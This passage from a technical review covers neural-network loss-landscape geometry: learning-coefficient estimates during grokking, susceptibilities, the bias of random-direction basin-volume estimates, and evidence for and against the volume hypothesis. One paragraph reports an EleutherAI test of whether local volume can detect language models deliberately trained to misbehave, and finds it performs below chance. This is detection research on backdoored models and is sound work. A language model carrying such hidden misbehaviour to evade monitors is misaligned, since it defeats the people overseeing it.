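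During the third phase, the estimate fell slowly in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The estimate therefore depends on both the behaviour and how the weights produce it. Elliott and colleagues think SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. That would fit the theory, but confirming it would require a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the same sampler.

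### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers reported it in 2022 in transformers learning modular arithmetic, where the task is to give the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. Cullen and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,024 hidden neurons on the same task, using p = 53 and 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs (a, b).

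Cullen and colleagues tracked the estimated local learning coefficient, λ, in 100 runs. Training accuracy quickly reached its maximum while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low. The estimate rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed. The pattern was similar for other primes, network widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The researchers interpret this pattern as a move from a memorising basin with a higher λ to a generalising basin with a lower one.

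Their formula for quadratic networks gives λ for the generalising solution, and they derived a separate formula for the memorising solution. For this network, the two formulas give the following values.

| Solution | Assumptions | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | the hidden layer stays at its random starting values | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising | both layers train, and the neurons are in general position | 80,896 |

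The formulas therefore give the generalising solution a higher λ, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower its λ. This network would have to use 343 or fewer for the generalising value to fall below the top of the memorising range, and 35 or fewer for it to fall below the bottom. The two formulas also count different weights. The memorising formula leaves out the frozen hidden layer, whereas the sampler moves both layers. The claim that λ falls during grokking therefore rests on the estimates, not the derivation. The derivation correctly predicts that the final estimates grow linearly with p, as they do with the number of neurons.

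This study also tracked a simpler measure, the total curvature, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It stayed close to the estimate of λ throughout grokking, and both peaked before accuracy rose and then fell. They diverged only afterwards, when the estimate of λ kept falling and then levelled off while the total curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues take this as evidence that λ captures something that curvature misses. They may be right, but accuracy had already stopped changing by then, and total curvature tracked grokking, the event λ was meant to explain, about as well as the estimate of λ did.

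Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could explain how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same task, 168 grokked. The change in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions was related to the delay in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. A similar test on 60 of the small networks with polygon solutions was inconclusive, because the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. One would expect a weak relationship if the delay depends mainly on the barrier between the two solutions. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work.

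### Susceptibilities

Changing the training data on purpose gives stronger evidence than watching a network train. Susceptibilities help researchers to decide which changes to make. A susceptibility measures how the sampled neighbourhood of a network would respond if the data shifted slightly towards a chosen example. Wang and Murfet define it for a part of the network as

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here φ is the rise in average loss when the sampler moves the weights in that part, ℓ is the loss on the chosen example, L is the average loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. If φ tends to be high in the samples where the network does especially badly on the example, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. The sign is negative because giving the example more weight in the data would make those samples less likely, which would lower the average of φ. Researchers can calculate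 χ for many examples from one set of samples, without retraining the network.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight language model. They calculated the susceptibility of each of the 16 heads to individual words in the training text, and found a group of words, mostly in repeated phrases, that was linked to the circuit. They then trained four new models for each of four settings, in which these words counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual. The circuit almost never formed when the words counted for nothing. It formed earlier when they counted 2 or 4 times as much, and the models trained at 4 times often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

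The method clearly found relevant words, but the outcome is easy to explain without it. If training doesn't reward a model for predicting repeated phrases, the model is unlikely to learn a circuit for repeating them. It would be useful to test whether choosing words by their susceptibilities works any better than choosing repeated phrases with a simple rule.

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a less obvious prediction about which training data would help a network learn. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16 × 16 grids in which the occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. The training grids varied in how many cells were occupied. To isolate what the network had learned about paths, the researchers calculated susceptibilities using only the cells that had to be occupied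 for a path to exist. From these, they predicted that sparser grids would be better for learning about paths. When they retrained the network on different mixtures of grids, the versions trained on a larger share of sparse grids learned to generate connected paths sooner.

The most direct test of λ is the bracket task, in which small transformers learn either to check nesting or only to count brackets. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose which kinds of example to add, then trained 100 new networks on each version of the training data. To see which algorithm a network had learned, they tested it on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A network that checks nesting rejects these strings and scores near 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores near 0.

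| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More strings that are almost nested | raise it for nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More strings with almost equal counts | raise it for counting | fell for both, and most for nesting | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings worked as planned. The strings with almost equal counts also moved the networks in the intended direction, but their effect on λ was not the predicted one. They were expected to make the counting solution more complex, and they made the nesting solution simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for susceptibilities, which describe very small changes. In both cases, the networks shifted towards the solution whose λ had fallen relative to the other, as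 the theory predicts.

This is the best evidence so far that λ affects which solution training finds, but it comes from only two changes to the data. Random guesses would get the direction of both shifts right a quarter of the time. The changed gradients, rather than λ, could also have caused the shifts. A stronger test would make many such changes and check whether the shift in λ predicts the outcome better than simpler quantities, such as each network's loss on the added strings.

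## How is the volume of a basin measured with random perturbations?

The local learning coefficient describes how fast the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases, but not how large the region is at any particular tolerance. To estimate its volume, researchers move the weights away from the solution in random directions and record the distance at which the loss exceeds the tolerance. With many weights, this procedure almost always greatly underestimates the volume, and the known corrections remove only part of the error.

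### The radius method

Huang and colleagues, who define a basin by a loss below 0.1, estimate its volume as follows.

1. Draw a random direction. For a network with d weights, this means drawing d independent numbers from a bell curve and scaling the list to length 1.
2. Move the weights from their trained values along this direction, and find the distance r at which the loss reaches the cutoff.
3. Raise r to the power d.
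4. Repeat for many directions (they used 3,000), average the values of r^d, and multiply by the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The power d appears because the volume of a thin cone of length r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d. In two dimensions, for example, doubling the length of a thin slice of a disc quadruples its area. Averaging over all directions adds up the cones and gives the exact volume of the region that straight lines from the solution can reach.

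The method evaluates the loss repeatedly and needs no gradients. Fan and colleagues used 500 directions to measure each volume, which took 50,000 passes through the dataset at their resolution.

### What straight lines miss

This method measures a star domain, a region that contains the whole straight path from its centre to each of its points. In the two-weight network with correct output 2, the region with loss below 0.1 is a strip that follows the valley floor and has infinite area. Starting from (1.41, 1.41), a line straight across the valley leaves the strip after a distance of 0.15. A line along the valley leaves after 0.80, because the floor curves away from it. Together, all the straight lines from this point cover an area of only about 0.96.

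Fan and colleagues show that, for a network of this kind, this area is the same from every point on the valley floor. Doubling one weight and halving the other maps the strip onto itself, keeps straight lines straight and leaves areas unchanged. They leave open whether the result holds for larger networks, but in general it does not. For a ReLU neuron with ten incoming weights and one output weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the output weight multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰/2 = 512 without changing the function. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling their random directions as Li and colleagues do.

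In high dimensions, measuring a basin along straight lines from a point inside it can miss nearly all of its volume. *Basins with tentacles* (2021) studied coupled oscillators that settle into one of many steady patterns, and found that each pattern's basin of attraction resembles an octopus, with most of its volume in the tentacles. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) proves this in the limit of many oscillators. For 1,000 oscillators, its formulas put the nearest edge of the basin's central part at a distance of about 2.2 from the pattern. A typical straight line from the pattern first leaves the basin at about 19 and then re-enters it many times, and most of the basin lies about 57 away. Low-loss regions of neural networks may have a quite different shape, so these results show how the method can fail, but not whether it fails for networks.

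### Why the answer is almost always too small

The radius method also poorly estimates the volume of the region that straight lines do reach. Suppose this region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 10 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. An ellipsoid's volume is the product of its radii times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Here the product is 10⁵⁰⁰ × 0.1⁵⁰⁰ = 1, so the ellipsoid has the same volume as that ball.

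A random direction has about half its squared length along the long axes and half along the short ones. The distance r to the boundary then satisfies

1/r² ≈ ½ × 1/10² + ½ × 1/0.1² = 50.005,

so r is about 0.14. The short axes determine almost the whole result, because a line leaves the ellipsoid as soon as it has gone too far along any of them. Raising 0.14 to the power 1,000 gives about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰, so the estimate is too small by some 850 orders of magnitude.

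Scherlis and Belrose describe the error using two kinds of average. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, which is 1 here. The squared distance along a typical direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii. This is never larger than the geometric mean of the squared radii, and it is much smaller when the radii vary a lot.

The method is still unbiased, because averaging over all possible directions gives the exact volume. For this ellipsoid, nearly all of that average comes from directions with only about a ten-thousandth of their squared length along the short axes, where the boundary is about 7 away. Fewer than one random direction in 10⁸⁰⁰ is like this, so in practice none will ever be sampled. With 3,000 directions, the estimate would typically still be more than 800 orders of magnitude too small. The error would not show in the measurements, because nearly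 all the radii would lie between 0.13 and 0.15.

In a large network, the longest radius determines the estimate. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer than in the others counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much as each of them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimate was very close to the largest sample even in a network of only 4,810 weights.

Large overestimates are unlikely. Since the estimate can't be negative and is right on average, the chance that it is at least 10^m times the true value is at most 1 in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound on the volume of the star domain. Comparing two regions by their lower bounds can still be misleading. The table illustrates this with three shapes in 1,000 dimensions, giving volumes as multiples of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

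| Region | True volume | Typical estimate from one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ellipsoid with radii 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ |
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ | 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ |

The method estimates that the small ball is far larger than the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid is 699 orders of magnitude larger. Fan and colleagues argue that relative sizes can still be used when the differences between networks exceed the errors, and they found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500. This is good evidence against random error, but it doesn't rule out a bias that depends on the region's shape, since such a bias would be nearly the same with either number of directions.

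### Drawing the long directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error with importance sampling, which draws important directions more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, to get a vector v. They then measure the distance r to the boundary along v and average (r/|v|)^d instead of r^d, where |v| is the length of v. P must have determinant 1 so that multiplying by it leaves volumes unchanged.

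For the ellipsoid, the ideal P stretches directions tenfold along the long axes and shrinks them tenfold along the short ones. The vector v then has a length of about 7, which is exactly the distance to the boundary in that direction. The ratio r/|v| is therefore 1, and every direction gives the correct volume.

In a real network, nobody knows the shape of the region in advance. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the ideal preconditioner would be proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian, but the full Hessian is far too big for most networks. Scherlis and Belrose instead use statistics that the optimiser Adam has already collected during training. Adam keeps a running average of the squared slope along each weight to set its step sizes. They treat a low average as a sign of low curvature and stretch the random directions along those weights.

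They compared several preconditioners on the network with 4,810 weights, which classifies handwritten digits and is small enough to compute the full Hessian. Because overestimates are very unlikely, the largest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate.

| Preconditioner | Result |
|---|---|
| None | lowest estimates |
| Full Hessian | very similar to none |
| Adam's running average of the slope | in between |
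| Diagonal of the Hessian, exact or approximate | much higher |
| Adam's running average of the squared slope | much higher, similar to the diagonal |

The full Hessian's weak performance is surprising because it contains everything in its diagonal and much more. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the directions of lowest curvature at the solution may be slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends farthest. The two-weight network shows that curvature can be a poor guide to how far the region extends. A straight line along the valley from (1.41, 1.41) leaves the region after 0.80, although the curvature in that direction is zero, which would predict that it never leaves. This doesn't explain why the diagonal does so much better, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know why.

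### Infinite volumes and unfinished training

Some regions have infinite volume even when they include only points that can be reached from the trained weights along a straight line. In the digit images, several pixels are blank in every held-out image, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's outputs on those images. The radius is therefore infinite in any direction that changes only those weights.

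Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace ordinary volume with probability under the Gaussian distribution used to set a network's initial weights. The local volume is then the chance that a newly initialised network would land in the region. Each direction contributes the integral of the Gaussian density times r^(d−1), from the trained weights out to the boundary. This integral stays finite even if the boundary is infinitely far away. EleutherAI, the research group where both work, notes that this Gaussian is centred on zero, whereas learning coefficient estimates use one centred on the trained weights. A region farther from zero therefore has a smaller local volume than a region of the same shape closer to zero.

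They also replace the loss with the KL divergence from the original network's outputs. The boundary is where the average divergence reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), about a quarter of the divergence in the earlier "cat" and "dog" example. The KL divergence is zero at the starting weights and never negative, so the starting point is always a minimum. The method can therefore measure networks partway through training, whose loss could still fall as the weights move away.

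### The chance of drawing a language model at random

Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that weights drawn at random from its initial distribution have about a one in 10 to the power 360 million chance of matching the trained model's outputs to within 0.01 nats. They measured the outputs on 20 passages of text, about 11,000 tokens. Preconditioning the random directions with Adam's statistics raised the estimate by more than drawing extra directions without preconditioning realistically could have.

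The estimate covers one star domain and excludes the copies of the model produced by reordering its neurons, but including them would barely change the result at this scale. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10²⁵⁶⁸ orderings, and counting them all would change the exponent of 360 million by less than 0.001%.

The negative logarithm of this probability can be interpreted as a description length, on the same principle as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count. It comes to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one, so the description is inefficient. One reason is that the estimate is only a lower bound on the probability. Another may be that the Gaussian assigns very low density to weights that have grown during training. A weight six standard deviations from zero adds about 26 bits more to the length than one at zero, even if it needs little precision.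 Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

The basin's volume shrinks during training. In Pythia 31M it dropped rapidly at first, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. Estimates with and without preconditioning fell in parallel, which makes it less likely that the preconditioner created the trend. The volume also declined in an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. But the volume is measured as a probability, which would also fall if the weights simply grew, so the decline does not measure learning alone.

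Later work found few practical uses for the measurement. In networks learning modular addition, EleutherAI found that training generally reduced the volume, but networks with similar volumes could learn quite differently. For example, networks with GELU activations grokked more often than those with ReLU.

EleutherAI also tested whether local volume could reveal language models deliberately trained to misbehave. The group expected weight noise to change these models more than normal ones, but on average it changed them slightly less. When a small volume counted as suspicious, local volume scored 0.38 at detecting anomalous inputs, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A method based on the network's internal activity scored 0.76. After these results, the group had no plans to continue this line of research.

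### Volume and exponent

Local volume and the local learning coefficient λ describe different features of the volume law, V(ε) ≈ cε^λ. On a plot of log V against log ε, the height of the curve gives the volume at a chosen cutoff ε, and λ is the slope as ε goes to zero. If a quadratic bowl with a million weights is made half as wide in every direction, its volume falls by about 301,000 orders of magnitude at every cutoff, but λ stays at 500,000.

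With a finite dataset, the constant c can determine which region the posterior favours, as in the example of the two competing basins. A volume measured at a cutoff that matters in practice reflects both c and λ, but it applies only to that cutoff.

Scherlis and Belrose also measured volumes at a range of cutoffs, which gives a slope to compare with λ. For Pythia 31M the slope was close to d/2, the value for a regular model. The slope was similar for the 3.4-million-weight image classifier at cutoffs between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats. Published estimates of the local learning coefficient are well below d/2, so the two methods seem to give conflicting estimates of how degenerate trained networks are.

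Scherlis and Belrose offer two possible reasons. The KL divergence may be less singular than the training loss, since some changes to the weights alter the outputs without altering the loss. The Gaussian distribution also limits how far flat directions can extend, which could hide their effect on the slope. They suggest testing the second idea by replacing the Gaussian with a quadratic penalty added to the KL divergence.

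The radius method may produce a slope of d/2 even when a network is not regular. Suppose that 500 of a network's 1,000 weights have no effect, and that the KL divergence is quadratic in the other 500. If the free weights are confined to a fixed range, the volume is proportional to ε²⁵⁰, so λ is 250. But a random direction always moves some of the weights that matter, so the divergence along it grows as r², and the distance to the boundary is proportional to √ε. The method raises this distance to the power 1,000, which gives ε⁵⁰⁰. The slope is then 500, which is d/2 and twice the correct value. Averaging over a fixed set of directions doesn't change the slope. A measured slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network is regular.

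Another possibility is that the true slope at extremely small cutoffs is close to the regular value, because exact singularities are fragile, as Vaintrob also stresses in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. However, his argument doesn't show that 0.00001 nats is small enough for this. An independent measurement of volume would help settle the question. Scherlis and Belrose suggest combining SGLD runs at a series of temperatures, which they expect to be much slower than the radius method but potentially accurate enough to check it.

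### Measuring volume without straight lines

Two recent methods count low-loss weights even if the straight path to them from the trained weights crosses a region of high loss. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, fix a distance from the trained weights and average exp(−100 × loss) over all directions at that distance. The loss here includes a small penalty on large weights.

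Uniformly random directions would again miss most of the important settings. Bae and Jeong instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which starts with a large population of directions and increases the influence of the loss in stages. At each stage it tends to copy directions with low loss and drop those with high loss, then moves the remaining ones slightly to explore new settings. They tested it on a single-layer classifier, for which the answer in the limit of infinitely many weights is known from statistical physics. Their estimates approached this answer as the number of weights rose from 40 to 320.

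They then applied the method to networks with about 2,500 weights. When the labels of handwritten digits were random, the average fell steeply just outside the solution and rose again at intermediate distances. This rise didn't mean that the network was fitting its training labels again. When the labels were less random, the initial fall was gentler. Most of the difference between datasets was close to the solution, so a single number for flatness can't describe how the region changes with distance.

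*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) measures total volume without starting from any particular solution. Each weight in its networks is either 1 or −1, so N weights have 2^N possible settings. The paper estimates how many of these settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, counting settings in separate regions together.

Their Wang–Landau algorithm takes a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. It keeps a count for each combination of accuracies and raises that count at each visit. It accepts a move with probability g/g′, or always if this ratio is above 1, where g is the count for the current combination and g′ the count for the proposed one. The walk therefore tends towards combinations with low counts. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, their counts are proportional to the true numbers of weight settings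 that produce them. The algorithm then repeats the process with smaller and smaller increases to refine the estimate.

Every proposed move must be tested on the full training and test sets, so Pakman and colleagues used at most 600 training images and networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights.

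## Do networks that generalise well occupy larger basins?

Whether networks that generalise well have larger basins depends on which networks are compared. They have larger basins than networks trained to generalise badly. But in the loss landscape of a small dataset, a network trained only on that dataset has a larger basin than one trained on many more examples, even though the second generalises far better. Researchers made both comparisons to test the volume hypothesis, which claims that training finds solutions that generalise because those solutions occupy more of weight space.

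### Versions of the volume hypothesis

*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) linked good generalisation to large basins of attraction, and attributed only small differences between good solutions to the choice of optimiser. Ping-yeh Chiang and others proposed this idea as the "volume hypothesis" in 2022. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish three versions of it.

The strong version is that training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. The optimiser would then add no bias of its own, so two settings of the weights with the same loss and prior probability would be equally likely to result from training. A systematic difference between trained networks and random ones that fit the data equally well would refute this version.

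Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false, because it fails even inside a single quadratic bowl. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 10 in another. A posterior is about 3.2 times as wide along the flatter direction. Gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum exponentially, at a rate equal to the curvature. If the weights start equally spread in both directions, their spread after one unit of time is about 8,100 times as large along the flatter one.

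The basin version allows such distortions within a basin. It requires only that the chance of training ending in a basin be proportional to the basin's total volume under the prior. It would be false if training reached a smaller basin more often than a larger one with the same loss.

The weakest version compares two groups of solutions with low training loss, A and B, such as those that generalise well and those that don't:

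log(P(A)/P(B)) = log(volume of A / volume of B) + log(mean density in A / mean density in B).

Here P is the probability that training ends in the group, and density is how much more likely training is to end at a point than random initialisation is to pick it. This version of the claim is that the volume term is larger than the density term. If A has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of B, the average density in B would have to be more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that in A for training to end in B more often.

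The total volume of each kind of solution is what matters for generalisation. Ten thousand small basins have more total volume than one basin a thousand times the size of each, so measuring one basin of each kind can't settle the question. Pakman and colleagues also think that volume explains little by itself, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the weights. They consider the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions more fundamental.

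### Guessing weights until they fit

The most direct test of the strong version uses no gradients. This method, called guess-and-check, draws all the weights at random, tests them on the training examples, and repeats until a draw gets every example right.

Guess-and-check should find a function that generalises. If random weights produce the correct function one time in a million, guess-and-check tries about a million functions before it stops. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 200 examples with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. The chance that any of a million such functions fits is therefore below one in a thousand. This argument works only if the correct function is fairly common among random networks.

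Chiang and others reported that guess-and-check generalised about as well as SGD on tiny image tasks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to how SGD was initialised. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks from each method. With the original initialisation, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

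The original initialisation drew every weight from the range −1 to 1, which made the network's outputs large. Once SGD had classified every training image correctly, the loss and its slope were close to zero, so training nearly stopped while the boundary between the classes was still near the training images. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change which class gets the higher output.

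Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all the training images, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is strong evidence against the strong version on tasks of this size. Most of the weight settings that fit 16 images generalise worse than the ones SGD finds, so here the optimiser's bias affects generalisation more than volume does.

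Wider networks generalised better with SGD but not with guess-and-check. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess-and-check, and the same or worse with SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they expect depth to help when there is more data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that guess-and-check can fail completely in wide networks. The task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, using a product of weight matrices. With two matrices, each entry of the product is a sum over the hidden units, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent random numbers, and fitting the measurements doesn't help recover the rest of the matrix. The paper also proved that, for deep linear networks with normalised weights,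 guess-and-check improves with depth until it is perfect, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth.

### Does volume matter more with more data?

Guess-and-check is too slow for large datasets. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. With two classes, a random labelling fits 32 images about once in 4.3 billion tries. Random networks do better, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

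Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided this problem by approximating the posterior with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Skalse, who prefers to explain generalisation without λ, is a co-author. The team trained a million networks on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd, and drew a million samples from the approximate posterior. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions.

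SGD and posterior sampling found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. A function's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior, although the probabilities of functions that fit the training data range over many orders of magnitude.

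Some of this impressive agreement has a simple explanation. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one probability per image. If the same few images are hard for both methods, the methods will agree on which functions are probable. The experiment also compares predicted labels rather than weights, so SGD could reach these functions in an unusual part of weight space.

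Pakman and colleagues tested datasets of intermediate size, using their method for counting networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. They compared the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image with the test accuracy of trained networks. The table gives their results for the smallest of three architectures on handwritten digits. Gradient descent used all the training images at each step.

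| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's advantage fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. It shrank in most of the other comparisons too, though for a deeper network on the same digits it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and others (2026), who used larger datasets and often found that the most common solutions generalised at least as well as SGD's. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had found similarly high test accuracy among the most common solutions to a small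 spiral task.

The trend is less clear when comparing error rates rather than accuracies. In the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Against SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. Part of the gap in accuracy therefore shrinks because both methods get closer to 100% accuracy, and it is too early to say that volume alone would be enough with large datasets.

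### Poisoned networks have smaller basins

Poisoning experiments measure individual basins instead of sampling all of weight space. Huang and colleagues varied how much of each training batch was poison, meaning extra examples that reward wrong answers. This changed test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed above 99.5%.

Their largest experiment used photographs of house numbers, with poison data drawn from 531,000 extra images. The ordinary network reached 97.1% test accuracy and the poisoned one 28.2%, both with 100% training accuracy. Basin volumes were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger for the networks that generalised well. A volume difference of that size can come from a small difference in width. With 269,722 weights, the size of their CIFAR-10 network, a 9% larger radius in every direction is enough.

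Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the margin, the distance between the training points and the boundary between the classes. On the two-spiral task, the poisoned network's boundary passed close to many training points and left some in small regions surrounded by the other class. A slight change to the weights moves the boundary enough to misclassify these points, so the basin is narrow.

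They also designed a task on which a preference for wide margins should do harm. The two classes can be separated by a circle that runs through the gap between two rings of points. Training produced the circle when the gap was wide, but when they narrowed the gap, it produced complicated boundaries that stayed away from most of the points. This is better evidence of a preference for large basins than the poisoned networks are, because it comes from ordinary training.

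Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment with an image classifier of 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10. They measured local volume on 1,024 held-out images. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without preconditioning. Its volume was also smaller when they used only clean training images, on which both networks behaved alike. The measurement can therefore detect poor generalisation without any examples of it.

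For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first slowed learning, and that a network that has learned less has a larger volume. Later, the poisoned network had to store its wrong answers as well as the right ones. Volume is therefore a poor guide to generalisation unless the networks fit the training data equally well.

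Fan and colleagues extended the comparison to fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set made the basins noticeably smaller, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10.

These experiments fit the volume hypothesis, but they are an easy test of it because nobody expects ordinary training to produce a network that gets most test images wrong. The experiments also measure the low-loss region around each solution, not the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of those starting points directly, since it is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces a given behaviour.

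### More data leads to smaller basins

Fan and colleagues compared networks that had all learned correct labels, but from different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution in the loss landscape of those 60 images, although training on those 60 alone never produces it. The researchers measured the basins of networks trained on the smaller and larger datasets in the 60-image landscape. They made the same comparison for CIFAR-10, the two-spiral "swiss roll" task and addition modulo 97.

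In the smallest landscapes, networks trained on the small dataset always had the largest basins and generalised worst. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random directions from the small-data network extended farther before crossing the cutoff than any direction from the network trained on the full dataset, so the difference in basin size didn't come from a few unusually long directions.

This fits the volume hypothesis. Many solutions fit 60 images, and training finds one that has a large basin but generalises poorly. Adding images raises that solution's loss above the cutoff, so its basin disappears. The basins of solutions that generalise better also shrink, but more slowly, until one of them is the largest and training finds that solution. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, at every dataset size, networks trained on that amount of data had larger basins than networks trained on more.

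The same result contradicts the claim that flatter solutions always generalise better, because in this case the sharper networks did. The claim can still hold for a fixed dataset. Fan and colleagues generally found larger basins and better test accuracy when they kept the data the same and used smaller batches or sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that avoids solutions where the loss rises steeply nearby. Most sharp solutions generalise badly, as the poisoned networks show, but additional correct data helps training find the rare ones that generalise well.

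The argument from description length also applies only to a fixed amount of data. Wilson's bound depends on the description length divided by the number of examples, so with 1,000 times as many examples, the description can be 1,000 times as long for the same guarantee. A network trained on more data can therefore need more precise weights and still generalise better.

### A power law, and two exceptions

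On the image tasks, the largest distance to the cutoff, r, followed a power law in the number of training images, D. Over three orders of magnitude, r was proportional to D^α, with α negative. Here Fan and colleagues measured each network in the landscape of its own training data. The table gives some of the exponents, with the test accuracy after training on a thousandth of the data and on all of it.

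| Dataset and network | Accuracy, 0.1% of data | Accuracy, all data | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.18 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | −0.23 |

For the fully connected MNIST network, a thousandfold increase in data shortens the distance by a factor of about 3.6. Because the network has some 235,000 weights, the estimated volume falls by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, have exponents closer to zero. Fan and colleagues suggest that when an architecture suits the data, the loss landscape for a small dataset already resembles the one for a large dataset, so adding data changes it less.

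The power law may be real, but its exponent α depends on how it is measured, so the particular values can't be treated as constants of the dataset. For the fully connected MNIST network, lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changes α from −0.18 to −0.26, and not scaling directions to the size of the weights changes it to −0.09. In a quadratic bowl with zero loss at the bottom, a lower cutoff would shorten all distances by the same factor and leave α unchanged.

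The swiss roll and modular addition were exceptions. With enough training data, the networks that training found had smaller basins than some networks trained on even more data, and there was no sign of a power law. Fan and colleagues reply that many small basins could together occupy more volume than a few large ones. They also note that the differences were about as large as the variation between random seeds.

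Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by this method. A large basin supports the hypothesis, but a small one doesn't count against it, because there may be many others like it. Testing the reply would require estimating how many basins of each kind there are, or measuring total volume as Pakman and colleagues did.

### Grokking towards a smaller basin

Fan and colleagues also tracked basin volume during grokking, in a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 97 from about a third of the possible pairs. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose greatly and the basin shrank substantially, while the training loss hardly changed. The basin shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was still on its early plateau. Training an MNIST network for longer changed its basin volume only slightly.

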